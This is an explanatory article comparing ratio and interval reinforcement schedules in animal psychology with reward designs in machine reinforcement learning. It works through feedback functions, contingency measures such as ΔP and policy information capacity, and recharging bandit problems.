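# Ratio-like and interval-like reward structures in machine reinforcement learning

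## Ratio schedules, interval schedules and machine rewards

In reinforcement learning, a learner comes to repeat the actions that bring it reward. Psychologists have studied this in animals for over a century, and since the second half of the twentieth century computer scientists have written programs that learn in broadly the same way. In both fields, someone has to set the rule that connects behaviour with reward, which psychologists call a schedule of reinforcement and engineers call a reward function.

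Animal researchers divide most schedules into two families. A ratio schedule gives reward after a certain number of responses, so a rat that presses its lever twice as fast eats twice as often. An interval schedule makes reward available after a certain time and gives it for the next response. A rat on an interval schedule has to press now and then to collect its food, but pressing faster than a modest pace earns it almost nothing more. Psychologists have studied the distinction for decades because animals behave differently on the two schedules, and seem to learn different things, even when they earn the same amount. Machine rewards also vary in how much more a machine earns by acting more often or better, though engineers rarely describe them in these terms.

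### The four basic schedules

Around 1930, the American behaviourist B. F. Skinner was making his own food pellets for his rats. When he was running out one Saturday afternoon, he asked himself why he had to reward every lever press. This question eventually led to a book, *Schedules of Reinforcement* (Ferster and Skinner, 1957). The book draws on over 70,000 hours of recordings, mostly of pigeons pecking at a key for food, and researchers still use its definitions.

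On a fixed-ratio (FR) schedule, food follows a set number of responses. Under FR 100, the hundredth peck brings food and the count starts again. A café card that earns a free coffee after every ten paid ones works the same way. A variable-ratio (VR) schedule varies the number from one reward to the next around a set average, so under VR 100 food might come after 20 pecks and then after 170. *Explaining Performance on Interval and Ratio Schedules with a Molar View* (Baum, 2025) suggests gambling as an everyday example, since more play brings more payouts but the player cannot tell which bet will win.

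On a fixed-interval (FI) schedule, a reward becomes available a set time after the last one. Under FI 5, the first peck five minutes or more after the last reward brings food, and earlier pecks bring nothing. Similarly, some mobile games have a bonus chest that refills four hours after the player last opened it, and tapping it sooner earns nothing. On a variable-interval (VI) schedule, the wait varies around an average. Baum's example is an expected email, where one can only wait and check. In the standard form of both schedules, an available reward remains until the learner collects it, so a single well-timed response is enough.

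Computers can simplify variable schedules by using random draws instead of a prepared list. For a ratio schedule, the computer gives every response the same chance of reward. For an interval schedule, it gives every second the same chance of making a reward available. *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior* (Perez and Dickinson, 2019) compares the ratio version to foraging from a source that never runs down, and the interval version to foraging for nectar, which replenishes over time after a visit depletes it. Suppose an interval schedule has a 1 in 60 chance of making a reward available each second, and an animal has just collected one. The chance that its next response is rewarded is under 2% after one second, about 15% after ten seconds and about 63% after a minute. On the ratio schedule, the chance stays the same however long the animal waits.

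### Feedback functions and a matched case

A feedback function is the curve that shows how the reward rate changes with the response rate under a given rule. For a ratio schedule it is a straight line:

Y = nB

Here Y is the number of rewards per minute, B is the number of responses per minute, and n is the chance that any one response brings a reward. That chance is 1 divided by the ratio, so under VR 31 it is 1/31.

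For an interval schedule the usual form is a curve that rises and then flattens:

Y = B/(tB + a)

Y and B mean the same as before, and t is the average interval in minutes. The symbol a reflects how the learner spreads its responses over time. Baum explains that a equals 1 when responses come more or less at random and exceeds 1 when they come in bouts separated by pauses.

The formula is easy to derive when a is 1. After each reward, the timer takes t minutes on average to make the next one available. If the learner responds at random B times a minute, its next response then comes after another 1/B minutes on average. Each reward therefore takes an average of t + 1/B minutes, so the reward rate is B/(tB + 1) a minute. When B is very small, nearly every response earns a reward. When B is large, the 1/B hardly matters and the reward rate is just under 1/t, the maximum the timer allows. The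 value of a is larger when responses come in bouts, because a reward often becomes available during a pause and isn't collected until the learner responds again.

Researchers have argued over the exact shape of the interval curve, although Perez and Dickinson note that it is well accepted that the curve has to flatten at high response rates. The shape is hard to determine with animals because experimenters can't set a pigeon's pecking rate at will. In *Modeling VI and VDRL feedback functions*, Silveira, Siqueira and colleagues (2021) simulated the responses instead, with 500 one-hour sessions at each rate up to 200 responses a minute. They found that a function Baum had published in 1981 did best among the candidates.

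Now take a variable-ratio 31 schedule and a variable-interval schedule with an average of one minute, with a set to 1. The formulas give these rewards per minute:

| Responses per minute | VR 31 | VI 1 minute |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| 30 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 60 | 1.94 | 0.98 |
| 120 | 3.87 | 0.99 |

At 30 responses a minute, both schedules yield about 0.97 rewards a minute, or roughly one reward per 31 responses, so nobody could tell them apart by the animal's average reward rate. The difference appears only when the animal changes its pace. Doubling to 60 responses a minute doubles the food on the ratio schedule but adds under 2% on the interval schedule. If each animal instead keeps up just one extra response a minute, the ratio animal gets one more pellet every 31 minutes, while the interval animal gets one more about every sixteen and a half hours.

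Under an interval schedule, how strongly reward depends on responding is partly determined by how fast the learner is already responding. An animal that slows from 30 responses a minute to 5 loses about 14% of its food on the interval schedule, compared with 83% on the ratio schedule. At one response a minute, the animal on the interval schedule gets only half a reward a minute, and if it stops responding it gets nothing.

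Animals respond very fast on ratio schedules and at a moderate pace on interval schedules. Baum reports an experiment that recorded the times between a pigeon's rewards on a ratio schedule, then used them to set an interval schedule for the same pigeon, so that food came at about the same rate on both. Over the middle range of food rates, the pigeons still pecked faster on the ratio schedule. Animals on ratio schedules also give up if the experimenter raises the required number of responses too far, whereas animals on interval schedules keep responding however rarely food comes.

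### What the animals learn

Psychologists also want to know whether an animal presses a lever because it wants what the lever produces. They test this with outcome devaluation. The experimenter trains the animal to work for a food, makes that food unwanted, and then returns the lever to see whether the animal presses less. No food comes during the test, so the animal can draw only on what it learned in training. Perez and Dickinson illustrate the method with a 1981 study by Adams and Dickinson, in which hungry rats pressed for one kind of pellet, sugar or grain, and got the other kind free. With the lever removed, the experimenters made the rats ill after they ate one of the two kinds, until the rats refused it. When the lever returned, rats averse to the pellet they had earned pressed less than rats averse to the free one. Psychologists call pressing goal-directed if it falls after the food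 is devalued, and a habit if it continues regardless.

Earlier attempts to show the effect had failed, and they had all used variable-interval schedules, whereas Adams and Dickinson used a variable-ratio schedule. In 1983 Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams compared the schedules directly. Because the two groups might differ in how much food they got, the experimenters yoked them, setting one rat's schedule from another rat's record. In one comparison, ratio rats had the same chance of food per press that interval rats had experienced. In another, interval rats got food at the same rate per minute as ratio rats had earned. Both times the ratio-trained rats pressed less after devaluation and the interval-trained rats did not. Neither the chance of food per press nor the amount of food per minute can explain this on its own; when food per minute was equal, the ratio rats pressed faster and so got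 less food for each press. Other laboratories have replicated the result, and people show something like it. In Reed's investment game with students, described in *Reinforcer devaluation affects within-bout responses to a greater degree than bout-initiation responses*, news that a currency had collapsed reduced responding on ratio schedules but had limited effects on interval schedules unless the intervals were short. Researchers dispute the explanation. Dickinson has long held that animals learn from the correlation between their response rate and the reward rate, but Garr, Bushra and colleagues varied that correlation on interval schedules and found that the rats were goal-directed regardless.

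### How machines learn from reward

A machine learner has a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network. Lambert's textbook on training language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces the idea with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The situation is the current temperature, and the actions are "heater on" and "heater off". At first the policy switches the heater more or less at random, and the temperature swings widely. After a lot of trial and error, the policy turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm.

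One complete attempt at the task, from start to end, is an episode. For the thermostat it might be a single day. The reward is a number that the program receives after an action, for instance 1 for every minute in which the room is close to 70°F and 0 otherwise. An action can have consequences long after it, so the program needs a longer view than the next reward, and this is the return: the total reward that follows an action, usually with a discount for delay. Writing r₀ for the immediate reward, r₁ for the next one and so on, the return is

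r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 counts in full if it comes at once, as 0.9 if it comes one step later, and as about 0.35 if it comes ten steps later.

Learning depends on how one action compares with the alternatives. Suppose the room is cold and the policy is equally likely to turn the heater on or leave it off. Turning it on has an expected return of 8 and leaving it off has an expected return of 4, so the policy's average is 6. The advantage of an action is its expected return minus that average, so "on" has an advantage of +2 and "off" has an advantage of −2.

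A policy gradient method makes actions more likely in proportion to their estimated advantage. It does so by adjusting the numbers inside the network, its parameters. After trying an action, the program changes each parameter by

step size × advantage × slope

where the slope is the rate at which the logarithm of that action's probability rises as the parameter rises. Take the simplest possible policy, with a single parameter θ and a probability of 1/(1 + e^−θ) for "on". At θ = 0 that probability is 50%, and the slope for "on" is 0.5. With a step size of 0.1 the program adds 0.1 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.1 to θ, and the probability of "on" rises to about 52.5%. Had it tried "off" instead, both the advantage and the slope would be negative and θ would rise by the same 0.1. In practice the program doesn't know the figures 8 and 4. It has to estimate them from the returns that it happens to get, which makes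 real updates much rougher than this one.

A policy gradient depends on the differences in return between actions rather than on the total reward. If an outside source added 100 to the return whatever the thermostat did, the expected returns would be 108 and 104, the average would be 106, and the advantages would still be +2 and −2. If both actions led to the same return, such as 6, both advantages would be zero and the policy would stay the same on average, however large that return was. The matched schedules above give the same total reward at 30 responses a minute, but they differ in how much the reward changes when behaviour changes.

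The same terms apply to language models. In the usual set-up for training on human feedback, as Lambert describes it, the situation is a prompt, the action is the entire response, and one such exchange is a complete episode. The whole response receives a single reward, usually without discounting. The policy starts from a model that has already learned a great deal from text, whereas the thermostat starts from nothing.

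Pigeons in the laboratory set their own pace, and Ferster and Skinner measured their response rate. Most machine learners, by contrast, take one action per time step or give one response per prompt, so they cannot get more reward simply by acting faster. Any comparison with the schedules therefore has to replace response rate with how often the policy picks a useful action or how good its answer is.

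### Four ways to reward a machine

Four reward designs account for most current practice. A dense shaped reward gives the policy credit at most steps for visible progress, for example each time a robot's hand gets closer to a cup. A sparse end-of-episode reward comes only when the attempt is over and is one number for the result, such as 1 for a won game of chess and 0 for a lost one. A verifiable outcome reward comes from a verifier, a program or model that checks a language model's final answer against a key or runs its code against tests. Engineers call training with such rewards reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A reward model is a second neural network that engineers train on people's choices between pairs of responses so that it can give new responses a numerical score.

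Developers mix verifiable rewards with reward models. Lambert describes three phases in the training of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model first trains on filtered examples of worked reasoning, then goes through a long phase of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The final phase uses both verifiable rewards and reward models.

Few authors have compared these designs with the animal schedules, so any match between them rests for now mostly on definitions and arithmetic. The comparison also has to distinguish between several kinds of loose contingency, where contingency is psychologists' term for the degree to which reward depends on what the learner does. More action may add little reward (saturation), as on a fast-paced interval schedule. Reward may come without the action (free reward), as when a timer delivers food whatever the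 animal does, which makes the feedback function flat. Reward may also depend fully on the action but arrive late (delay), or vary for reasons unrelated to the action (noise). An interval schedule is a clear case of saturation and need not involve the other three.

How strongly does reward depend on action in each of the four machine designs? Where the dependence is weak, is the cause saturation, free reward, delay or noise?

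## How to measure the dependence of reward on action

Psychologists and computer scientists have each devised measures of how much reward depends on action, and these measures often give different results. One of the most widely used in psychology gives the same value for a ratio schedule and an interval schedule that yield the same reward per press, even though, in the example below, extra pressing earns ten times as much on the ratio schedule.

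### Slope and elasticity

The slope of a feedback function is the extra reward per minute that comes from one extra response per minute. On a ratio schedule it is simply n, the chance that a response pays, however fast the learner responds. For the interval curve of the last section it is

a/(tB + a)²

At 30 responses a minute, the slope of reward rate against response rate is 1/31 on the VR 31 schedule and 1/961 on its matched one-minute interval schedule. But at one response a minute, the interval slope is 1/4, nearly eight times the ratio slope, so a very slow animal gains more by speeding up on the interval schedule than on the ratio schedule.

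The slope depends on the unit of reward. If food is measured by weight, doubling the size of the pellets doubles the slope. Elasticity avoids this problem because it is the percentage change in reward for a 1% change in responding, or the slope times B/Y. It is 1 at any response rate on a ratio schedule, but a/(tB + a) on an interval schedule, which is 0.5 at one response a minute and about 0.03 at 30 responses a minute.

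Both measures use long-run rates, so they leave out delay and noise. If every pellet came an hour late, the animal would still earn the same number per day at each response rate. Elasticity also doesn't distinguish between extra responses earning little and some of the reward being free. Suppose a feeder adds one free pellet a minute to the VR 31 schedule. At 30 responses a minute, the animal now gets 1.97 pellets a minute, of which it has earned 0.97, and the elasticity falls from 1 to 0.49. The slope is still 1/31, because an extra response earns as much as before.

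### ΔP

The standard measure of contingency in psychology is ΔP ("delta P"):

ΔP = P(reward | action) − P(reward | no action)

The vertical bar means "given". If food follows half of all lever presses and also arrives in a fifth of the moments without a press, ΔP is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. ΔP ranges from +1, where the reward always follows the action and never comes without it, to −1, where the action prevents a reward that would otherwise always come. *Context and Time in Causal Learning* compares ΔP to a correlation coefficient, except that ΔP applies to events that either happen or don't and measures a relationship in only one direction.

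ΔP is well suited to free reward. Perez and Dickinson describe a 1980 experiment by Hammond in which a rat's first press in any second had a fixed chance of earning food. Hammond then also delivered food at the end of seconds without a press. When both chances were the same, ΔP was zero, and the rats did not keep up their earlier pressing. Rats that get a lot of free food also spend more time eating, which might explain the drop without any learning about contingency. Balleine and Dickinson addressed this in 1998 by varying the kind of food. Their rats had a 5% chance of food per press and a 5% chance of free food in each second without one. They pressed more when the free food was a different kind from the food they were working for, because pressing then still affected which food they got.

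A learner's own behaviour affects the ΔP it experiences. *Dysphoric Mood States are Related to Sensitivity to Temporal Changes in Contingency* gives the example of someone who has 20 chances to act and takes 18 of them. This leaves only two occasions to learn what happens without the action, and someone who acts every time has no chance to learn this.

It must also be decided what counts as "no action". This is clear when trials are separate, but a rat in a box spends most of its time not pressing, and that time could be divided into any number of non-presses. Hammond divided it into seconds. *Reconceptualized Associative Learning* notes that when Rescorla reviewed the idea of contingency in 1967, nobody had a formula for it in continuous time, and that the formula now available comes from information theory. *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between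 events* applies this approach to signals such as tones. It compares the rate of food while the tone is on with the rate over the whole session, so there is no need to count occasions when nothing happened.

In experiments with separate trials, ΔP also does not account for the delay between cause and effect. *Assessing Evidence for a Common Function of Delay in Causal Learning* reports that people rated a cause lower when its effect followed after two or five seconds than when it followed immediately, although the effect was equally likely.

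ΔP also leaves out saturation, which is a more serious omission when comparing schedules. Perez and Dickinson cite a 2001 study in which Reed had people press a space bar in a fictional investment task. He matched the chance of a reward per press across ratio and interval schedules, so ΔP did not favor either, but people on the ratio schedule judged their presses more effective at producing the outcome.

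### Pressing now or pressing later

The following calculation doesn't come from the literature, so it is worth doing in full and checking by a second method. It uses the simplest form of interval schedule, with time divided into steps. At the start of each step, if no reward is already waiting, one becomes available with probability q and stays until a press collects it. The policy presses with probability p at every step, without knowing whether a reward is waiting.

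Let u be the chance that a reward is waiting when the policy makes its choice, which is also the chance that a press pays. A reward can be left over from the previous step because the policy didn't press, and the chance of that is u(1 − p). Otherwise a new one may have just become available. In the long run, therefore,

u = u(1 − p) + [1 − u(1 − p)]q

and solving for u gives

u = q/(p + q − pq)

If p is 0.5 and q is 1/19, u is 0.1. The matched ratio schedule rewards each press with a fixed probability of 0.1, so at this rate of pressing both schedules give one reward every 20 steps on average. Neither schedule gives a reward on a step without a press, so ΔP is 0.1 for both.

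Now suppose the policy has one free choice between pressing and not pressing, then continues as usual. On the ratio schedule, a press yields an average reward of u and has no effect on later rewards, so its net gain is u.

On the interval schedule, a press makes no difference when nothing is waiting. When a reward is waiting, a press collects it at once, whereas holding back leaves it for a later press. That later press may gain nothing from the leftover reward, because a new one might have become available by then anyway. Let w be the chance that the leftover reward does turn out to be an extra one. On the next step, this requires that the schedule would not have produced a new reward (chance 1 − q). Then either the policy presses and collects the extra reward (chance p), or it doesn't press and the same situation repeats:

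w = (1 − q)[p + (1 − p)w]

The solution is w = p(1 − q)/(p + q − pq), which equals 1 − u. Collecting a waiting reward gives 1 now and reduces later reward by 1 − u, a net gain of u. A reward is waiting with probability u, so the average net gain from pressing is u².

The second route uses the reward per step, which is p times u, or pq/(p + q − pq). Its slope with respect to p is q²/(p + q − pq)², which is again u². The elasticity is u, compared with 1 on the ratio schedule.

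In the example, a press has a net gain of 0.1 on the ratio schedule and 0.01 on the interval schedule. Over 1,000 steps, raising a policy's chance of pressing from 0.5 to 0.6 would add about 100 presses. Those presses would bring ten more rewards on the ratio schedule and less than one more on the interval schedule.

### The advantage

When the policy presses half the time, its average return is midway between the returns for pressing and holding back. Pressing therefore has an advantage of +0.05 on the ratio schedule and +0.005 on the interval schedule, while holding back has advantages of -0.05 and -0.005. Schedules are easier to compare by the difference in return between pressing and holding back, which is 0.1 on the ratio schedule and 0.01 on the interval schedule, because it doesn't depend on the average return.

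Unlike ΔP, the advantage includes an action's effect on later rewards, so it reflects the saturation, but how strongly depends on the discount factor γ. If γ is 0.9, a reward collected later is worth less than one collected now, and the gap on the interval schedule rises from 0.01 to about 0.026. If γ is 0, only the present step counts and the gap is 0.1 on both schedules, the same as ΔP, so a learner would have no reason to treat the two schedules differently.

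As with animals on interval schedules, the gap also depends on how often the policy already acts. With the same q, a policy that presses on only 5% of steps finds a reward waiting about 53% of the time, and its gap on the interval schedule is about 0.28.

The advantage is a difference between average returns, so it does not account for how much returns vary around those averages. In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) list the advantage among more than half a dozen ways that researchers quantify an action's influence, and leave open which is best.

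### The policy gradient as a covariance

In the form that Pignatelli and colleagues give, the policy gradient is proportional to the average of

advantage × ∇ log π(A|S)

Here π(A|S) is the probability that the policy gives to action A in situation S, and ∇ log π is the slope from the last section. The probabilities of all the actions must add up to 1, so making one more likely makes others less likely, and the policy's average of ∇ log π in any situation is exactly zero. When one of two quantities averages zero, the average of their product is their covariance, a measure of how far they rise and fall together. The gradient in a given situation is therefore

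Cov(return, ∇ log π(A|S))

Adding the same number to every return changes neither the covariance nor the thermostat's advantages. The covariance also gives the size of the update. For the one-parameter policy in the thermostat example, ∇ log π is 1 − p after a press and −p after holding back, so the covariance is p(1 − p) times the gap in expected return between the two actions. When p is 0.5, the covariance is 0.025 on the ratio schedule and 0.0025 on the interval schedule.

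A gradient can be small even when the contingency is tight. If the policy already presses 99% of the time, p(1 − p) is about 0.01, and the gradient on the ratio schedule falls to a twenty-fifth of its former size because the policy has little left to change. Each press is still worth exactly as much as before.

Perez and Dickinson propose that animals do something similar. Their simulated animal divides time into 20-second samples, remembers the last 20, and computes the correlation between the numbers of presses and rewards in each sample. A correlation is a covariance divided by both standard deviations, so noise lowers the correlation but leaves the covariance the same on average. When the chance of reward per press was equal, the simulated animals experienced a lower correlation on interval schedules than on ratio schedules, in line with the judgments of Reed's participants. Delaying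 the reward also lowers the correlation. With a delay of 16 seconds, only presses in the first four seconds of a sample produce food within that sample, and with a delay of 32 seconds none do. Real rats also press less as the delay grows from 16 to 64 seconds. In a 2019 experiment by Urcelay and Jonkman, a 20-second delay removed the effect of outcome devaluation.

The covariance is an average over endless experience, so a real learner has to estimate it from samples. Suppose a learner on the ratio schedule compares the immediate rewards after presses and after pauses. It needs about 36 presses and 36 pauses before the expected difference of 0.1 is twice its standard error, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. If a coin toss adds half a point to the reward or subtracts half a point from it at every step, the learner needs about 236 of each.

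On the interval schedule, the learner can't judge an action by its immediate reward alone, because the action also affects later rewards. If the learner instead adds up all the reward over the next 100 steps, without the coin, each total includes random variation from the other 99 steps. By a rough calculation, it then needs about 3,800 presses and 3,800 pauses on the ratio schedule, and about 340,000 of each on the interval schedule.

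### Information between action and return

Arumugam, Henderson and Bacon (2021) argue in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* that learning is slow in sparse-reward tasks because the learner's actions carry too little information about the return. Engineers often attribute the slowness to the sparsity itself. But adding a fixed positive number to the reward at every step would remove the sparsity, while the best policy would stay the same and be no easier to find.

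The argument holds only if episodes have a fixed length. If an action can end the episode early, a constant bonus rewards the learner for prolonging it. Designers use this effect deliberately in Hopper and Walker2d, two standard tasks with simulated walking robots. The reward at each step includes a constant 1, and the episode ends if the robot falls over. The constant affects what the policy learns because a robot that falls forfeits all the later bonuses.

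Arumugam and colleagues measure information by comparing two distributions. One is the distribution of the return Z after a particular action a in situation s, written p(Z|s,a). The other is the distribution of the return in that situation whatever the action, p(Z|s). Their difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log[p(Z|s,a)/p(Z|s)] over the returns that follow the action. Averaging this over the situations and actions that the policy meets gives the mutual information

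I(A;Z|S)

The mutual information between action and return is in bits when the logarithms are base 2. One bit is the information in one fair coin toss. If the mutual information is zero, seeing the return doesn't help identify the action that came before it.

When the return in the ratio example is the reward from a single step, a press is rewarded with probability 0.1, holding back is never rewarded, and the overall probability of reward per step is 0.05. The divergence is about 0.030 bits for a press and 0.074 bits for holding back, so on average the reward carries 0.052 bits about the action. The coin that adds or subtracts half a point halves this to 0.026 bits without changing the advantage. Delay also reduces the information. If the food for a press comes ten steps later, the return has to cover eleven steps to include it, and ten of those steps may bring food for earlier presses. If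 the learner can't tell which press a pellet belongs to, that return carries only about 0.0035 bits about the press in question.

Mutual information, however, does not show which action is better. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 1, and another gives 0 or 2 with equal chance. Both have an expected return of 1, so neither has an advantage and a policy gradient does not favour either. Yet the return always reveals which action was taken, so if the policy picks each half the time, the mutual information is one bit. Multiplying every reward by a thousand would not change this value, because the probabilities would stay the same. A policy cannot learn from returns that carry no information about its actions, but high mutual information does not guarantee that the information is useful.

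Arumugam and colleagues call a task information-sparse if I(A;Z|S) is below some small threshold for every policy that learning might start from. Their example is a large grid with a reward at one goal square. A policy that moves at random will almost never reach the goal, so nearly every move leads to a return of zero and the moves carry almost no information about the return. If the reward is instead minus the distance to the goal, almost any move changes the return. Pignatelli and colleagues restate the definition to cover all policies, which makes it harder to meet. A task that no beginner ever solves could be information-sparse under the original definition but not under the restated one, because a skilled policy would reach states where its actions affect the return.

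In the same survey, Pignatelli and colleagues distinguish sparsity from delay, which they say the literature often confuses. When outcomes are delayed, actions may always affect them, but late. They trace low influence either to an environment so random that actions hardly matter or to goals so rare that most actions make no difference. A low I(A;Z|S) is consistent with either cause. They also note that Arumugam and colleagues' comparison of return distributions was still theoretical, with no experiments showing that it works as a guide to credit.

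### Policy information capacity

Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Information Capacity*, did run experiments, with a related measure for whole policies. Policy information capacity (PIC) is the mutual information between a policy's parameters Θ and the total reward R of an episode:

I(R;Θ) = H(R) − average of H(R | Θ = θ)

H is entropy, which measures how unpredictable a quantity is. PIC is high when different policies get clearly different rewards and each policy gets much the same reward every time.

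The schedules in the worked example differ a lot in how much reward depends on action. Policies that press with probabilities between 0.3 and 0.9, each run for 1,000 steps, average between 30 and 90 rewards on the ratio schedule but between 47 and 52 on the interval schedule. Luck alone moves the interval total by six or seven in a typical run, so one episode on that schedule is almost no help in identifying which policy produced it.

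To estimate PIC, Furuta and colleagues generate many neural networks with random parameters and run each for many episodes without training. They sort the total rewards into bins and calculate the entropy of the rewards from all the networks together, then subtract the average entropy within each network. They also define a variant, policy-optimal information capacity (POIC), which replaces the reward with whether the episode counts as "optimal". An episode with reward r counts as optimal with probability exp((r − r_max)/η), where r_max is the best possible reward, so good episodes get more weight than bad ones. They set η, which controls how fast this probability falls as the reward decreases, to the value that makes POIC largest.

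They began with a toy task in which the reward lay one, two or three choices away. As the distance grew, PIC fell from 0.087 to 0.064 and then 0.050, and the average score of random policies also fell. They then turned to a harder test with 13 standard control tasks, from balancing a pole to running with a simulated humanoid. For each task, they sampled 56,000 networks and ran 1,000 episodes with each network. To estimate how solvable each task is, they averaged the results of between 10 and 23 learning algorithms or variants, using both their own runs and published results.

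POIC had a correlation of 0.81 with solvability, and 0.78 without the three tasks with the highest POIC. PIC had a correlation of −0.30, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero with only 13 tasks. PIC's correlation with an easier measure, the average score of random policies, was 0.40. This was still not statistically significant and was slightly below the 0.46 for the plain entropy of the rewards.

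PIC can be misleading about how well a task can be learned. The humanoid task has a PIC of 2.79, more than twice the pole-balancing task's 1.23, but the algorithms reach a normalized score of only 0.47 on the humanoid, compared with 0.97 on the pole. Humanoids following random policies fall over in many different ways and earn many different low rewards, which probably accounts for much of the PIC but gives little information about how to run. The humanoid's POIC is 0.00005, far below the pole's 0.15. For judging whether a task can be learned, it therefore seems much more useful to measure how much high rewards depend on behaviour than how much rewards in general do.

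Furuta and colleagues also kept the task the same and changed only the reward, which is closer to comparing reward designs. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to bring its tip to a target. They tried 16 reward functions, measured PIC for each with untrained networks, and then trained a policy with PPO, a widely used policy gradient method. Some of the results were:

| Reward in Reacher | PIC | Score after training |
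|---|---|---|
| Minus the straight-line distance (four scales) | 0.84 | 0.50 to 0.56 |
| −1 unless within 0.15 of the target | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| −1 unless within 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| −1 unless within 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| −1 unless within 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The rewards in the last four rows fit the argument about constants. Each is a sparse reward of 1 for being on target, with 1 subtracted at every step, so the arm gets −1 at nearly every step and the reward is almost never zero. With the smallest target, the policy receives a reward at every step but learns almost nothing from it. The four distance rewards differ in scale by a factor of ten but have practically the same PIC.

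Both PIC and POIC correlated significantly and positively with the score across all 16 reward functions, but three rewards that rise steeply close to the target scored only around 0.3 despite a PIC of about 0.77. In a second task, a maze, the paper lists the same figure for PIC and the score on each of the four sparse rewards. This looks like a copying error, so the Reacher results are safer to rely on. Each score measures success on the reward in question. Furuta and colleagues warn that a designer needs a reward that is easy to learn from and also reflects the real aim, and their measures cover only the ease of learning.

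They name the use of random networks as the biggest limitation. PIC and POIC describe the region where training starts, and both may change later. When they tracked the two measures through training on several tasks, both rose while the policy was improving and gradually fell once it had stopped. Across network designs, the correlation between PIC and the trained score ranged from 0.94 to −0.97, depending on the task and on how they drew the starting parameters.

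### Saturation, free reward, delay and noise

These measures allow a more exact description of two of the four kinds of weak link, saturation and free reward. Under saturation, an extra action adds much less than the average reward per action, because other actions would have collected most of its reward anyway. Free reward can arrive on every step or only on steps where the learner doesn't act.

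The table starts with a ratio schedule that has a 0.1 chance of reward per press and a policy that presses half the time, then weakens the link between pressing and reward in one way at a time. The figures are calculated from the formulas above. ΔP compares presses and rewards within the same step and counts a step as rewarded if its total reward is above zero. The last column roughly estimates, in millionths of a bit, how much information the total reward over the next 100 steps gives about one press.

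| Change to the ratio schedule | Slope, or gap with γ = 1 | Gap with γ = 0.9 | Elasticity | ΔP | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 380 |
| Saturation: the matched interval schedule | 0.01 | 0.026 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4 |
| Free reward: 0.05 added at every step | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 380 |
| Free reward: a 0.1 chance of reward at each step without a press | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
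| Delay: reward comes ten steps later | 0.1 | 0.035 | 1 | 0 | 380 |
| Noise: a coin adds or subtracts half a point at every step | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.05 | 61 |

Saturation is the only change that leaves ΔP at 0.1 while the slope falls sharply. A designer who checked only whether rewards tend to follow useful actions would find nothing wrong with the interval schedule.

The two kinds of free reward affect learning very differently. A bonus on every step leaves the policy gradient the same on average, although ΔP drops to zero because every step now brings some reward. Free reward given only on steps without a press replaces what a press would have earned, so pressing no longer brings more reward than not pressing. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* describes the mechanism in actor-critic learners, where a "critic" predicts the reward in a situation and an "actor" adjusts behaviour by the difference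 between the actual reward and that prediction. Free outcomes raise the prediction, so the reward for a press exceeds it by less and the actor changes less. If the press brings the same bonus, the reward and the prediction rise equally and the difference between them is unchanged.

Delay lowers ΔP when ΔP is calculated within a single step. If each press were compared with the reward ten steps later, ΔP would return to 0.1. Delay also lowers the gap for a learner that discounts, but it doesn't change the long-run rates. Noise reduces the information without changing the slope or the gap. More experience can make up for noise, and also for delay if the discount isn't steep. Where saturation or substitute rewards have made the gap very small, more data only helps the learner estimate it more precisely.

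## Machine tasks in which reward replenishes with time

In some machine-learning tasks, reward builds up while the learner is doing something else, as it does on an interval schedule. The clearest examples are variants of the bandit problem, in which a program repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms after the lever of a slot machine, and sees only the reward from the one it picks. In the textbook version, each arm gives the same average reward per play however often the program plays it, so every arm is a ratio schedule.

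### Bandits that recharge

*Recharging Bandits* (Kleinberg and Immorlica, 2018) describes a version of the bandit problem in which arms recover while unused. An arm's expected payout is an increasing, concave function of the time since the program last played it, so each further step of rest adds less than the one before.

The variable-interval schedule of the last section fits this model exactly. A press leaves nothing waiting, whether or not it found a reward, so the chance that the next press pays depends only on q, the chance per step that a reward becomes available, and τ, the number of steps since the last press:

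p(τ) = 1 − (1 − q)^τ

This chance rises by less with each further step of rest, as the model requires.

Fixed-interval schedules match machine tasks less closely. *Non-Stationary Bandits under Recharging Payoffs* (Papadigenopoulos, Caramanis and Shakkottai, 2022) considers arms that give no reward until a set number of rounds after the last play, and full reward from then on. Playing such an arm too early restarts the count, whereas an early press on a fixed-interval schedule has no effect. (Psychologists call a rule that restarts the clock differential reinforcement of low rates.) This difference disappears in "blocking bandits", where an arm is unavailable for a known number of rounds after each play (*Last Switch Dependent Bandits with Monotone Payoff Functions*, 2023). Blocking resembles a cooldown in a video game, where a player who casts a spell has to wait ten seconds before casting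 it again. Rate limits on software tools are similar, since calls above the limit fail.

Most of the motivating examples involve people who get tired of things. Papadigenopoulos and colleagues mention listeners who lose interest if a music service keeps playing the same artist. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Multi-Agent Combinatorial Bandits with Nonstationary Rewards* (2025) applies the idea to visits by community health workers, who can see only a limited number of patients in each period. In these cases, the learner is the program that picks the songs or schedules the visits, and the person's response recovers with time.

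Finding the best order of plays is NP-hard even when the recovery of every arm is known exactly, which means that no known fast method always solves it exactly. A simpler approach is the greedy rule, which always plays the arm with the largest immediate reward. According to *A Last Switch Dependent Analysis of Satiation and Seasonality in Bandits* (2021), this rule collects at least half of the best possible total if recovery is concave, but it can do arbitrarily badly in more general settings. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 if it was last used at least ten rounds ago but only 0.01 if it was used more recently, and the only alternative is to wait. The greedy rule uses the action every round and averages about 0.01 per round, while using it every tenth round averages 0.1.

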